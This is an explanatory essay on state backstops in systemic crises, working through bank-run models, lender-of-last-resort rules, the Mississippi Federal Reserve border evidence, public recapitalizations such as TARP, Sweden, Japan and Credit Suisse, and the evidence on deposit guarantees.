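# State backstops and emergency interventions in systemic crises

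## What is a backstop, and how could it limit the damage of a crisis?

A backstop is outside support that is available when a system can no longer support itself. Legislatures set up some backstops years ahead, such as deposit insurance, and officials improvise others over a weekend. A central bank acts as a backstop when it lends to a commercial bank whose depositors are rushing to withdraw their money. Governments use such support mostly in systemic crises, which are failures that spread until a whole system, such as banking or electricity, stops doing its job. One example is the American banking collapse of the Great Depression, in which roughly 9,000 banks failed (Correia, Luck and Verner, *Bank Failures*, 2026). Much of the evidence on backstops comes from banking because it breaks down so often. *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Laeven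 and Valencia (2026), lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025.

The kind of support that can help depends on whether an institution is illiquid or insolvent. A bank is illiquid if its assets are worth more than its debts but it cannot pay what is due now, like a landlord who owns a $1 million building but has no cash for a $200,000 bill due tomorrow. A bank is insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth, for example if it owes depositors $100 and holds loans that will only ever repay $85. Lending to the illiquid bank lets it meet its payments until its own assets pay out. The insolvent bank would still be $15 short after a loan, so somebody has to put in new money or take the loss.

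Support also changes behaviour before any crisis by creating moral hazard, which means taking more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Several American states insured deposits before the federal scheme of the 1930s. Correia and colleagues describe how insured banks in those states lent heavily during the farm boom of the First World War while running down their cash and capital, then took steep losses when crop prices fell.

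Judging whether a backstop worked requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe how many American banks would have failed in March 2023 if the authorities had guaranteed no deposits.

### How a run can break a solvent bank

In a run, many creditors withdraw at once because each expects the others to withdraw. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account.

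Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in $1. It holds $25 in cash and has lent out the rest. The loans will repay $80 next year but would sell for only $45 today. The bank is solvent because its cash and loan repayments will total $105, against $100 of deposits. As in the Diamond–Dybvig model, it pays people in the order they arrive, and those who wait until next year share whatever is left.

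The bank can pay the first 25 withdrawals from cash without loss. After that it has to sell loans, and it gives up $1.78 of next year's repayments for every dollar it raises (80 divided by 45). If *w* people withdraw, with *w* between 25 and 70, the bank has 80 − 1.78(*w* − 25) dollars left for the other 100 − *w*. This is enough to pay each of them a full dollar only if *w* is below about 31.4.

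| Depositors withdrawing today | Share of loans sold | Left for those who wait | Each waiting depositor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | $105.00 | $1.05 |
| 25 | none | $80.00 | $1.07 |
| 31 | 13% | $69.33 | just over $1.00 |
| 32 | 16% | $67.56 | $0.99 |
| 50 | 56% | $35.56 | $0.71 |
| 70 | all | nothing | nothing |

So the bank can pay everyone in full if no more than 31 people withdraw. If all 100 do, it has $25 in cash and $45 from the sale. It pays the first 70 in the queue, and the last 30 get nothing.

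A depositor who doesn't need her dollar this year decides whether to withdraw it based on what she expects others to do. If she expects 25 others to withdraw, she waits, because waiting gets her $1.07 and withdrawing gets her $1. When everyone in her position does the same, only those 25 withdraw, as she expected. If she expects everybody else to run, she runs too, because waiting gets her nothing, while a random place in the queue gives her a 70% chance of a dollar. When everyone in her position does the same, the run she expected happens and the bank fails, even though nothing has happened to its borrowers.

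Diamond and Dybvig argue that a bank's fragility comes with the service it provides. Savers do not know when they will need their money, and they cannot insure against needing it early, because no insurer can check whether the need is real. A bank can pool this risk. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example with 100 savers who each deposit $1 and a project that returns $1 per dollar if stopped early and $2 if left to finish. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. When 25 people do, it liquidates $32 of its $100 investment, the other $68 doubles in value, and the 75 who waited get about $1.81 each. A cautious saver prefers $1.28 or $1.81 to the $1 or $2 from investing alone, even though the average payout is slightly lower.

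The promise of $1.28 also makes a run possible, because 79 early claims would exceed the bank's $100. A depositor who expects more than about 56% of the others to withdraw does better by joining them. A bank that promised only $1 for early withdrawals would be safe from runs, but its customers could do as well by holding the project themselves.

Almost anything can make depositors switch from waiting to running, provided that everyone sees it. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, and even sunspots. Diamond adds that a false newspaper story can start a run even among people who know it is false, because they expect other readers to act on it. Tucker, in *The lender of last resort and modern central banking*, compares banks with house insurers. A homeowner who loses faith in the insurer cannot claim until the house has been damaged, whereas a depositor who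 loses faith in a bank can withdraw at once.

### How often runs kill sound banks

Loans in the Diamond–Dybvig model carry no risk, so every run in the model is on a healthy bank. Real loans can go bad, so it matters how many historical failures fit the model. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that many banks of the 1930s were illiquid but solvent, and Friedman later called the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930, a perfectly good bank. Later historians found that it had expanded fast, lent heavily against real estate that was falling in value, and used fraud to hide its weakness.

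Correia and colleagues put illiquidity and insolvency on one scale, the return on a bank's loans. Suppose a bank has deposits *D*, cash *C* and loans *L*, and a forced closure destroys a share ρ of the loans' value. The bank is insolvent if each dollar of loans returns less than (*D* − *C*)/*L*. If the return is above that but below (*D* − *C*)/((1 − ρ)*L*), the bank is solvent but a run can still destroy it. The bank in the example owes $75 more than its cash, and a hurried sale loses 44% of what its loans would repay. It is insolvent if the loans will repay less than $75, and safe from runs only if they will repay more than about $133. At $80, it is solvent but near the bottom of the wide range in which a run can destroy it. Weak banks are the ones in danger, and during a panic an outsider would struggle to tell whether the loans would repay $80, leaving the bank solvent, or $70, leaving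 it insolvent.

Historical records suggest that most failed banks were below the band. From 1865 to 1934, receivers of failed American national banks collected on average 75% of what the banks had owed. Correia and colleagues calculate that, before federal deposit insurance, runs on solvent banks made up 8% of failures if closure itself destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed a fifth of the bank's value. Government examiners blamed runs or illiquidity in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures.

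Strong banks did suffer runs, but they usually survived. They borrowed from other banks, got money from their owners, made a show of delivering truckloads of cash, or suspended withdrawals until an audit showed they were sound.

I don't think these figures refute the model. They count only failures, and a bank that closes for weeks hurts its town even if it never enters receivership. The examiners' records are also limited for the Depression, when runs seem to have mattered more than in other periods. But the figures are a reason to expect less from emergency lending alone, and they show that some banks survived panics before any state backstop existed.

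### What backstops have in common

If all 100 depositors of the example bank ask for their money, it is $75 short. If a lender advances $75 against the loans, every depositor gets a full dollar. The lender is repaid from next year's $80, which leaves room for interest of more than 6%. The lender has to advance 94 cents for each dollar the loans will eventually repay, when buyers are offering only 56. If the loans turn out to repay only $60, the depositors still get their money, but the $15 loss falls on the lender instead of on them.

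A believable promise can have the same effect as the loan. If the state guarantees every deposit, nobody gains by running, and in the model the state never has to pay. Tucker similarly argues that creditors are less inclined to run when they know a central bank is willing to lend, and that if they run anyway, the lending reduces forced sales.

Electricity grids and supply chains fail for other reasons, but their backstops have a similar structure. Most power stations need electricity to start, so a grid that has lost all power depends on black start generators. These can start without support from the system, according to a definition quoted by FERC, the US federal energy regulator. A country cut off from fuel or medicines needs the goods themselves, from a strategic reserve or by emergency transport. In each case, the backstop provides something the failing system lacks (cash, a promise,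 starting power or goods) from a source that has not failed with it.

A backstop must draw on a source of support that does not depend on the failing system. A central bank can create money as long as people trust its value. A government can tax, and Diamond and Dybvig point out that it can tax even depositors who have already withdrawn, whereas a private insurer can promise only what its reserves will cover. A black-start generator works because engineers designed it to run without the grid, and a stockpile works because someone filled it before the shortage. A central bank outside the United States cannot create dollars for banks that owe dollars abroad, and Laeven and Valencia suggest this may be one reason poorer countries guarantee bank debts less often.

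An announcement can sometimes end a bank run, because expectations drive runs. In the other systems, such as electricity and medicine supply, an announcement cannot replace the missing power or drugs.

Even in banking, the promise creates a problem once loans are risky. Diamond and Dybvig observe that if a central bank must always rescue banks that run short of cash, banks have reason to take the same risks, since they will all be rescued together. If the central bank can refuse, depositors may run for fear that it will. Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve could choose whether to lend and lent little.

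### The historical limit on harm

The damage from the worst crisis on record, the historical limit on harm, is a flawed guide to how bad a future crisis could be because it includes the effects of intervention. It equals the damage that would have occurred without intervention, minus what the intervention averted, plus what it made worse. Historians can measure only the total, so they have to estimate each part.

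On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a lender in California, withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility, and the authorities protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which was also suffering a run. Laeven and Valencia judge that early intervention kept the runs from spreading, and they leave these failures off their list of systemic crises. If they are right about the intervention, their list omits a clear success of a backstop.

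Unless losses are severe, Laeven and Valencia count a crisis as systemic only if the authorities took at least three of six kinds of major action, such as nationalizing banks or guaranteeing their debts. This also biases their list, which contains few crises that ran their course without major intervention.

In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) tried to get around this by searching for the interventions themselves. They found 1,946, the earliest in Rome in the year 33, and grouped their data into 911 crises. Of these, 455 are "candidate crises" that the standard lists omit. In some, the authorities may have stopped a panic in time, while others may be real crises that earlier researchers missed.

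Compared with ordinary years, income per person fell short of its trend by a cumulative 17.6% of one year's GDP over the five years after a recognized crisis, and by 9.2% after a candidate crisis. This gap is not good evidence that rescues worked, because the candidate crises may have begun with smaller shocks, and governments stepped in during most episodes in both groups. The database includes some crises with no known intervention, but they make a poor control group, since a government may stay out because the trouble looks minor or because it has no money.

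Even widely shared beliefs about rescues are hard to test. In *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022), the Nobel Prize organisation credited the research of Diamond, Dybvig and Ben Bernanke with better management of every crisis since the Depression. That is plausible, but testing it would require knowing how those crises would have been managed without the research.

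"Without intervention" can mean the same banks in the same panic, with the central bank refusing to lend, or a world in which nobody had ever expected a rescue and banks had kept more cash and made safer loans all along. Advocates of free banking, who would abolish the central bank as lender of last resort, have the second meaning in mind. Tucker rejects their proposal because a bank's failure harms people who have no say in how it manages its risks. Still, a rescue could greatly reduce the damage from a given panic, while the expectation of rescue could make panics more frequent or larger.

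If intervention limited the damage in past crises, those crises don't show how bad things can get without it. Their value as a guide depends on how much of the damage was limited by rescuers and how much by the resilience of the systems themselves. This matters most for systems that may have no rescuer, including large numbers of interacting AI agents (AI systems that pursue tasks by taking actions themselves, such as trading or running software).

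## How do emergency loans and public capital stop a banking panic?

An emergency loan can carry an illiquid bank through a panic, but an insolvent bank needs new capital to cover its losses. Central banks make most of the loans as lenders of last resort, meaning they lend in a panic when nobody else will. The government usually provides the capital, because the money may be lost.

### Bagehot's rule

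In *Lombard Street* (1873), the English journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that in a panic the Bank of England should charge a very high interest rate and, at that rate, lend as much as people asked for on every good security. Economists usually shorten this to lending freely, against good collateral, at a high rate. Collateral is the assets a borrower pledges, which the lender keeps if the borrower does not repay.

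Bagehot thought turning away a single borrower with good security would spread alarm through the market within the hour. A high interest rate discourages people from borrowing as a precaution, which conserves the central bank's cash. Refusing bad security protects the central bank from loss, and Bagehot believed this did little harm because unsound borrowers were a small minority. That assumption is doubtful in a deep slump, when many borrowers have stopped paying.

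Bagehot argued that the Bank of England could not protect itself by refusing to lend, as some of its directors believed, because other banks would then withdraw their deposits from it. In 1866, after the London firm Overend and Gurney failed, the Bank held £5.8 million in reserve and lent £13 million of new money within days, until the government had to help. In the 1825 panic, it first cut its lending to protect a small reserve, and credit almost stopped. It then reversed course and lent against nearly anything of value. Bagehot credits the reversal with ending the panic, although two episodes cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

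### The steps of an emergency loan

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lends to individual banks through its discount window. According to its *Discount Window* page, a bank must sign legal agreements and pledge collateral before borrowing. It can usually pledge bonds within a day by moving them into a restricted account. Pledging ordinary loans takes longer because the Federal Reserve must make sure that its claim on them comes first. Staff then estimate the collateral's fair market value and subtract a discount, or haircut, based on how much the assets' prices move and how risky the borrowers are. After that, a sound bank only has to state the amount it wants and a term of up to 90 days. The money normally arrives at the close of business.

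The haircut limits how much a bank can borrow against its loans. The example bank from the previous section has 100 deposits of $1, $25 in cash, and loans that will repay $80 next year but would sell for only $45 today. If the central bank values the loans at $80 and applies a 10% haircut, it lends $72, and the bank can pay 97 depositors immediately. It can pay all 100 only if the haircut is 6.25% or less.

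The valuation matters more than the haircut. If the central bank valued the collateral at the panic price of $45, it would lend $40.50, and the bank would have to close with about a third of its depositors unpaid. Bagehot therefore wanted the Bank of England to accept whatever counts as good security in ordinary times. The temporary facility the Federal Reserve opened in March 2023 went further by lending against the face value of bonds whose market value had fallen.

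A high interest rate can also hurt a bank that is only just solvent. If the example bank borrowed $75 for a full year at 7%, it would owe $80.25, more than its loans will repay. Borrowing the same amount for three months at 10% a year would cost it less than $2 in interest. The Federal Reserve no longer follows this part of the rule closely. Since March 2020 it has charged sound banks the top of its target range for overnight rates, and only weaker banks pay more.

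A bank may not get an emergency loan in time if it has not prepared to borrow. *Federal Reserve's Discount Window* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes how two banks struggled to borrow from the Federal Reserve in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank was still trying to pledge collateral on the day it failed. Signature Bank had not tested its access in five years and offered assets that the Federal Reserve could not accept. Both banks had also pledged collateral to the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and could not transfer it quickly. The discount window closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, 4 p.m. in California, before Silicon Valley Bank could secure a loan.

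### The fear of being seen to borrow

A bank that borrows from the central bank may frighten its depositors, who take the loan as a sign of trouble. If sound banks avoid borrowing for this reason, the banks that do borrow are weaker on average, and a loan becomes a more reliable sign of trouble. A penalty rate probably makes this worse, since a bank that could borrow more cheaply elsewhere would not pay it.

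Hu and Zhang describe how banks made little use of the Federal Reserve's discount window when lending between banks froze in late 2007. The Federal Reserve responded by auctioning loans to groups of banks. Armantier and Sarkar (2011) estimate that banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the discount window, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues explain that banks feared others in the market would identify them as borrowers, even though the Federal Reserve kept their names secret at the time. Since 2010 the law has required it to publish the names after two years. Three-quarters of the banks in a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service said that publication discouraged them from borrowing.

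The law professor Hal Scott (2026), in *Stigma and the Discount Window*, doubts that banks' reluctance to borrow from the window makes crises worse. Banks may prefer the Federal Home Loan Banks because they are often cheaper and accept collateral on better terms. Nobody has shown that a bank failed because stigma kept it from borrowing. Silicon Valley Bank did try to borrow from the window, and other banks' borrowing there rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion in the six days after 9 March 2023. Scott's argument is strongest for banks facing imminent failure. But a bank that waits until then may not have time to move its collateral, and the 2007–08 estimates do not measure the harm from that delay.

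### When a loan is not enough

Suppose that the example bank's loans will repay only $60. Its assets are then worth $85, $15 less than it owes. If the central bank knows this and lends with a 10% haircut, it advances $54, and 79 depositors leave with a full dollar. The other 21 share the $6 left after the central bank is repaid, and get less than 29 cents each. Had the bank stopped payments at the start and waited for its loans to come in, everyone would have received 85 cents. The central bank's loan moves most of the loss onto the depositors who were slowest to leave, without reducing the total.

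If the central bank wrongly believes the loans are worth $80, it lends $72 and loses $12. The margin for error is small, because a fall of just over 6% in the value of the loans, from $80 to below $75, makes the bank insolvent.

It is hard to value a bank's loans accurately during a panic. Few buyers are bidding, so the market price is low whether the loans are good or bad. The bank knows its borrowers best, but its managers have an incentive to be optimistic. The loans' true value also depends on whether the panic stops, since a shop that loses its credit may default on a loan it would otherwise have repaid. Supervisors can misjudge a bank's health even with full access to its books. The three large American banks that failed in 2023 all met the regulators' standard for being well capitalized until they failed. One of them, First Republic, borrowed $109 billion from the discount window after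 its run had become public, and it qualified for the loans meant for sound banks until three days before it failed. The Federal Reserve got its money back, but the Congressional Research Service could not say whether the lending had raised or lowered the risk to taxpayers.

Laeven and Valencia suggest that this uncertainty is one reason governments often lend for a long time before they add capital. Another is that they may have no money for capital. In the median crisis in their database, central bank lending peaked at 20% of bank deposits and foreign liabilities.

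### The Mississippi experiment

Emergency lending and bank failures both rise in a panic, so comparing the two across crises is weak evidence of whether lending helps. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, found a better comparison in Mississippi, where the border between two Federal Reserve districts ran through the middle of the state. Each district had its own regional Reserve Bank, which in 1930 made many of its own lending decisions.

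The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta served the southern half of Mississippi. It followed Bagehot's rule and had rushed cash to troubled areas in four earlier panics. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose directors believed that credit should shrink in a recession, served the northern half. It limited its lending in panics. When it did lend, it demanded government bonds on top of the usual collateral, so a bank had to hand over $2 of its most liquid assets to get $1 of cash.

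The banks in the two halves were similar. They followed the same state law, which allowed each bank only one office, and the same examiners inspected them in rotation. In 1929 the average bank in both halves held 38% of its assets in cash and other liquid assets. The northern banks had slightly more capital, at 13% of assets compared with 11% in the south. The counties differed more. Cotton took up 80% of farm acres in the north and 58% in the south, and northern farms carried heavier mortgages. Near the border, the cotton shares were closer, at 78% in the north and 68% in the south.

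Mississippi's banking panic originated outside the state. On 7 November 1930, Caldwell and Company, a financial conglomerate in Tennessee, collapsed. Mississippi's banks had no links with it, but the newspapers were full of bank scandals, and on 19 December the state closed three banks. The next day a larger bank placed itself under state control after the suspicious death of its president. Runs spread across the state within a week, 49 banks quickly closed, and deposits fell by nearly 30%.

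In the three weeks after Caldwell's collapse, the Atlanta Fed increased its total credit to banks in its district by more than $8.1 million, while credit from the St. Louis Fed fell by more than $11.8 million. Only about one in eight Mississippi banks belonged to the Federal Reserve System. Most of the others relied on larger city banks, which could borrow from the Federal Reserve and pass the cash on.

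| Year, July to June | South (Atlanta): suspended | North (St. Louis): suspended | South: closed for good | North: closed for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

A suspended bank is one that closed for at least a day, and some later reopened. In the year of the panic, northern banks suspended almost three times as often as southern ones, although they had done better the year before. The gap also appears among banks close to the border, where the weather, crops and customers were much the same. Richardson and Troost estimated that Atlanta's policy offset about four-fifths of the panic's effect on a bank's risk of failure, across six versions of their model.

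In July 1931 the St. Louis Fed dropped its opposition to intervention, eased its collateral demands and lent more. With both regional banks now willing to lend, failure rates in the two halves stayed close together through the next waves of closures, and roughly 8% of banks in each half closed for good in the year after the change. The similar rates make it unlikely that northern banks were simply worse. They are weaker evidence that the new policy saved those banks, because Richardson and Troost attribute the later failures mostly to bad loans and a shrinking economy.

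They also looked for other explanations. The runs started in the centre of the state, and eastern Mississippi, which was closer to Caldwell's headquarters, fared no worse than the west. In a sample of bank officers, no managers moved between the two halves of the state before the panic. The remaining possibility is a shock that hit the north for about ten weeks, stopped at the border and was not mentioned in any newspaper or official report they read.

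Bank lending and deposits fell less in the south. Between 1929 and 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by 18% in the south and 35% in the north, and their sales fell by 58% in the south and 66% in the north. Richardson and Troost compared counties and found that each dollar of lending lost when banks closed for good in the 1930–31 panic was associated with about $4 less wholesale trade a year. That is plausible because wholesalers borrowed for about three months at a time and could use the same dollar four times a year. Bank closures outside the panic showed little or no such link. The trade figures come only from 1929 and 1933, so they are less direct evidence than the daily records of bank closures.

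The Atlanta Fed was repaid with interest and made a profit. But the evidence comes from one farming state with many small banks, which resembled many of the places where American banks were failing but not New York's financial system.

### Were the failed banks insolvent?

Peter Temin (1976) and Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason (2003) argued that banks failed during the Depression mainly because the economy was contracting. Borrowers defaulted, asset prices fell, and the banks became insolvent. If that is right, emergency loans could have done little for them.

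Richardson and Troost applied Calomiris and Mason's statistical model to Mississippi, adding only a variable for which regional Federal Reserve Bank was in charge. A bank's condition and its local economy still predicted very well how long it would last, but banks in the Atlanta Fed's half of the state failed less often during the panic. The two views are therefore partly compatible, because weakness helps determine which banks are in danger and lending affects how many of them survive a panic.

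The examiners' reports also suggest that access to cash kept sound banks open. Examiners judged that 37 of the 67 northern banks that suspended during the panic had good assets, compared with only 3 of 12 in the south, where sound banks could get cash. The northern share is much higher than the one Correia and colleagues found. They attributed at most about a fifth of failures to runs on solvent banks, but they counted only national banks that went into receivership, over seven decades. The Mississippi figures cover mostly small state banks in a single panic and include those that reopened.

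Sales of the failed banks' assets also show how hard it is to value loans in a crisis. After the first round of sales, examiners estimated what the remaining assets were worth. Receivers in the south eventually collected 99% of the estimate, but those in the north collected only 80%. A 20% shortfall would reduce the example bank's $80 of loans to $64, below the $75 it needs. Richardson and Troost argue that receivers in the north collected less because they had far more assets to sell, which drove down the price.

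The Atlanta Fed had used the same policy in an earlier panic, which followed a clear economic shock. In April 1929 fruit flies infested Florida, and the federal government restricted fruit shipments and destroyed infested groves. Depositors in and around Tampa started runs in July, and the Atlanta Fed rushed currency to its member banks. Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson (2011), in *Arresting Banking Panics*, conclude that this stopped the panic, and estimate that twice as many banks would have failed without it. Emergency cash can evidently help even when a panic starts with real losses, as long as most banks can bear them. Jalil (2014), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, reached a similar conclusion from evidence along the border of the Atlanta district.

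### Public capital

Recapitalization means adding shareholders' money, in this case from the state, so that a bank can absorb its losses. If the example bank's loans are worth $60, it needs $15 to cover what it owes, and more than that to withstand any further loss. With $25 it could survive even if the loans turned out to be worth only $50. But if they are worth $60, its assets would exceed its deposits by just $10, so a state that owned every share would have paid $25 for shares worth $10. The other $15 would protect depositors. If the old shareholders kept half the bank, the state would also be giving them $5.

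In October 2008 the US Treasury offered capital to banks before anyone had publicly identified which ones were solvent. It started with $125 billion for nine large institutions and pressed them to accept together, so that taking the money would not mark any of them as weak. The programme eventually put about $205 billion into more than 700 banks. In return the Treasury got preferred shares, which carried no ordinary voting rights and paid a dividend of 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years. It also got the right to buy ordinary shares later.

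This capital made the banks safer, but investors still could not tell how large the losses would be. In spring 2009 supervisors stress-tested the 19 largest banking companies. They estimated how much each would lose over two years if the recession got worse, and whether it would have enough capital left. Projected losses totaled about $600 billion. Ten companies needed a total of $75 billion more capital. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise privately, but almost all of them found the money elsewhere.

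Publishing a bank's shortfall could start a run if nobody had agreed to fill it, so the Treasury's promise to do so was an essential part of the test. The figures also had to be believable. European supervisors passed Ireland's two largest banks in July 2010, but the country needed an international rescue four months later. The American test's own effect is harder to isolate because bank shares had started to recover in March 2009, two months before the results, and the government was supporting the banks in several other ways.

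Sweden tackled the losses earlier in its crisis. After a property crash in the early 1990s, the government guaranteed the banks' debts and set up an agency to examine each bank that asked for help. Banks had to write their bad loans down to realistic values, and shareholders took losses before the state paid. The government took full ownership of two large banks, Nordbanken and Gota, and moved their worst loans into separate companies that had years to sell the property securing them. Another large bank, SEB, applied for help but then raised money from its own shareholders. The state spent roughly 4% of a year's GDP, and estimates of the final cost after asset sales range from about 2% to almost nothing.

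Japan waited much longer to put public capital into its banks. Its share and land prices started falling at the beginning of the 1990s, but public anger over a small rescue of housing lenders in 1996 made politicians wary of spending more. After several large financial firms failed in November 1997, the government put ¥1.8 trillion into the major banks in March 1998. That proved too little, and it added ¥7.5 trillion a year later. In 2003 it had to put nearly ¥2 trillion into a single bank, Resona.

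A bank whose loans are worth $60 can keep reporting them at $80 if it lends its struggling customers the money to pay their interest. Many Japanese banks did something like this. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap found in 2008 that healthy companies invested and hired less in industries where banks were keeping many failing firms alive. Delay in recognizing losses therefore hurt the economy even without a bank run. Sweden recovered quickly, but it also let its currency fall sharply and exported to a growing world economy, so its recovery doesn't prove that speed alone made the difference.

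### Credit Suisse

The Swiss authorities combined a loan, a guarantee and a forced sale within a few days to deal with Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, which held about 14% of the banking system's assets. On 15 March 2023 its share price fell by nearly a quarter after its largest shareholder ruled out providing more capital. According to Laeven and Valencia, the Swiss National Bank provided 168 billion francs in emergency loans, about 20% of Swiss GDP. The loans let the bank keep paying its customers but did not attract investors.

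So the government pushed UBS, Credit Suisse's larger rival, to buy it over the weekend of 18–19 March. UBS agreed to bear the first 5 billion francs of losses on a set of assets it had not had time to examine, and the state agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses beyond that. The Swiss supervisor also cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, which bondholders challenged in court. Cancelling debt strengthens a bank much as new capital does. In the example, the bank with $85 of assets becomes solvent if its creditors' claims fall from $100 to $80.

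UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 without claiming anything under it. Laeven and Valencia judge that the quick action avoided potentially significant spillovers. But this kind of rescue needs a healthy buyer, and Switzerland no longer has a second bank the size of UBS.

### What rescues cost

In Laeven and Valencia's database of crises, governments spent a median of 6.7% of GDP on rescuing banks in high-income countries and 7.5% elsewhere. These figures are before any recoveries and include capital, the running costs of agencies that manage bad loans, and guarantees that the state had to pay. They leave out guarantees that nobody called on, so the Credit Suisse guarantee counts as zero. Laeven and Valencia note that such guarantees would be critical to any estimate of the risk a government took on.

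A costly rescue can look profitable if we only count the cash afterwards. Suppose a government buys bank shares for $20. There is a three-in-four chance that the economy recovers and the shares are worth $30, and a one-in-four chance that they become worthless. On average, the government gets back $22.50. But the loss would come in a slump, when money is scarcest, so a private investor might pay only $16 for the same shares. In that case, the government gives the bank a $4 subsidy by paying $20, even though it has a three-in-four chance of later reporting a $10 profit.

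Similarly, the US Treasury got back about $227 billion on the $205 billion it had put into banks through the capital programme. Yet in February 2009 a congressional oversight panel had estimated that the Treasury's early investments in financial firms, which cost $254 billion, were worth only about $176 billion when it made them.

In 2019 the economist Deborah Lucas estimated the direct cost of the main American rescues, including the price of risk, at about $500 billion, or 3.5% of GDP in 2009. More than half of that came from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose debts investors had long expected the government to back.

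## Do deposit guarantees stop bank runs, and what do they cost?

Unlike emergency loans and public capital, which require money on the day of the rescue, a guarantee costs nothing when a government announces it. It may never cost anything if the run stops and the banks are solvent. If the banks are insolvent, the government has promised to cover a loss before anyone knows how large it is.

### How a guarantee removes the reason to run

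A full guarantee removes the reason to run only if depositors believe that even the last in the queue will be paid. Suppose a depositor at the example bank thinks there is a 5% chance that the state won't pay. If everyone else runs, each dollar she leaves in the bank is worth 95 cents to her. If she runs too, she has a 70% chance of getting the full dollar from the bank and can still claim on the guarantee if she arrives too late, so running is worth 98.5 cents. She will run unless moving her money costs her more than 3.5 cents on the dollar. A household that would forfeit interest and have to open a new account may stay, but a foreign bank can move its money for far less.

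Governments guarantee deposits in two ways. Deposit insurance is a standing promise to repay deposits up to a fixed limit, usually from a fund that banks pay into. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each legal category of account, such as single or joint. A blanket guarantee is a promise, made in a crisis, to cover all or most of what banks owe, often including deposits of any size, bonds, and loans from other banks. No fund backs it, so its value depends on how much the state can tax and borrow.

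The failure of United Fidelity, an Indiana bank with $5.4 billion in deposits, shows how the standing American system works. Regulators closed the bank on 27 November 2026, First Citizens Bank took over nearly all of the accounts, and the customers kept their money. The FDIC expects its fund to lose $1.83 billion, or about 34 cents per dollar of deposits (Percival, 2026, *United Fidelity Shut In Biggest Bank Failure in Years*).

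Deposit insurance was only part of the reason American bank failures fell in 1934. Federal insurance began that January, and nine insured banks failed during the year, compared with thousands of banks in 1933. But the government had also just kept many of the weakest banks shut and was putting capital into thousands of others.

Partial insurance can fail to stop a run. In 2007 Britain's scheme covered the first £2,000 of a deposit in full and 90% of the next £33,000. Its designers left a share uninsured so that savers would choose their banks carefully. A saver with £35,000 at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, stood to lose £3,300 if the bank failed and might have waited months for the rest. Savers queued outside its branches for days, until the government guaranteed their deposits in full.

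### Evidence from 42 crises

Laeven and Valencia (2008), in *The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises*, examined 42 crises. In 14 of them, the government explicitly guaranteed the whole banking system. In six, it guaranteed only certain banks or, in Norway's case, promised support without a formal guarantee. The other 22 had no guarantee.

They measured withdrawal pressure by how much banks owed the central bank each month, as a share of the banks' deposits and foreign debts. A bank that is losing deposits borrows from the central bank to replace them, so this borrowing should stop growing when withdrawals ease.

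After a guarantee of the whole system, the borrowing grew roughly 12 percentage points a month more slowly. That estimate allows for International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes, bank restructuring plans and pressure on the currency. But it is statistically significant only if the effect is assumed to start the month after the announcement, and it loses significance if the guarantees in Finland and Mexico are given other plausible start dates. Laeven and Valencia also found no statistically significant change in deposits themselves. Restructuring plans had a much larger and more reliable effect than guarantees.

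Central bank lending fell substantially after Malaysia, Mexico and Finland announced their guarantees, but it kept rising in Ecuador and Indonesia. Events in those two countries suggest why their guarantees failed. Ecuador introduced a tax on financial transactions along with its guarantee, and people rushed to withdraw their money to avoid the tax. Indonesia announced its guarantee in January 1998, soon after one of the president's sons had in effect reopened a bank that the authorities had closed.

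Foreign creditors hardly responded to guarantees, although most guarantees covered them. If anything, they left faster just after the announcement, which may be why central bank lending fell mainly from the fourth month. They can move their money cheaply, so a small doubt is enough to make them leave. They may also fear that the government will pay its own residents first, or pay everyone in a currency that is losing value. South Korea guaranteed its banks' foreign debts in August 1997, but the panic spread after creditors learned in December that the country had far fewer usable dollars and far more short-term foreign debt than they had believed.

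### What selection does to the results

Governments choose whether and when to issue a guarantee, which can make guarantees look better or worse than they are. If a government acts at the height of a panic, withdrawals may ease afterwards because the most nervous depositors have already left. Laeven and Valencia added crises without guarantees partly to allow for this, but those crises have no announcement date from which to measure a recovery. Governments also often took other measures at the same time. Thailand and Turkey, for example, each agreed an IMF programme in the same month as their guarantee.

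The sample may leave out panics that a guarantee stopped early, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. Laeven and Valencia did add two such cases, Turkey in 1994 and Honduras in 1999. Many governments in the sample also had little credibility, so a trusted government might get better results than the average.

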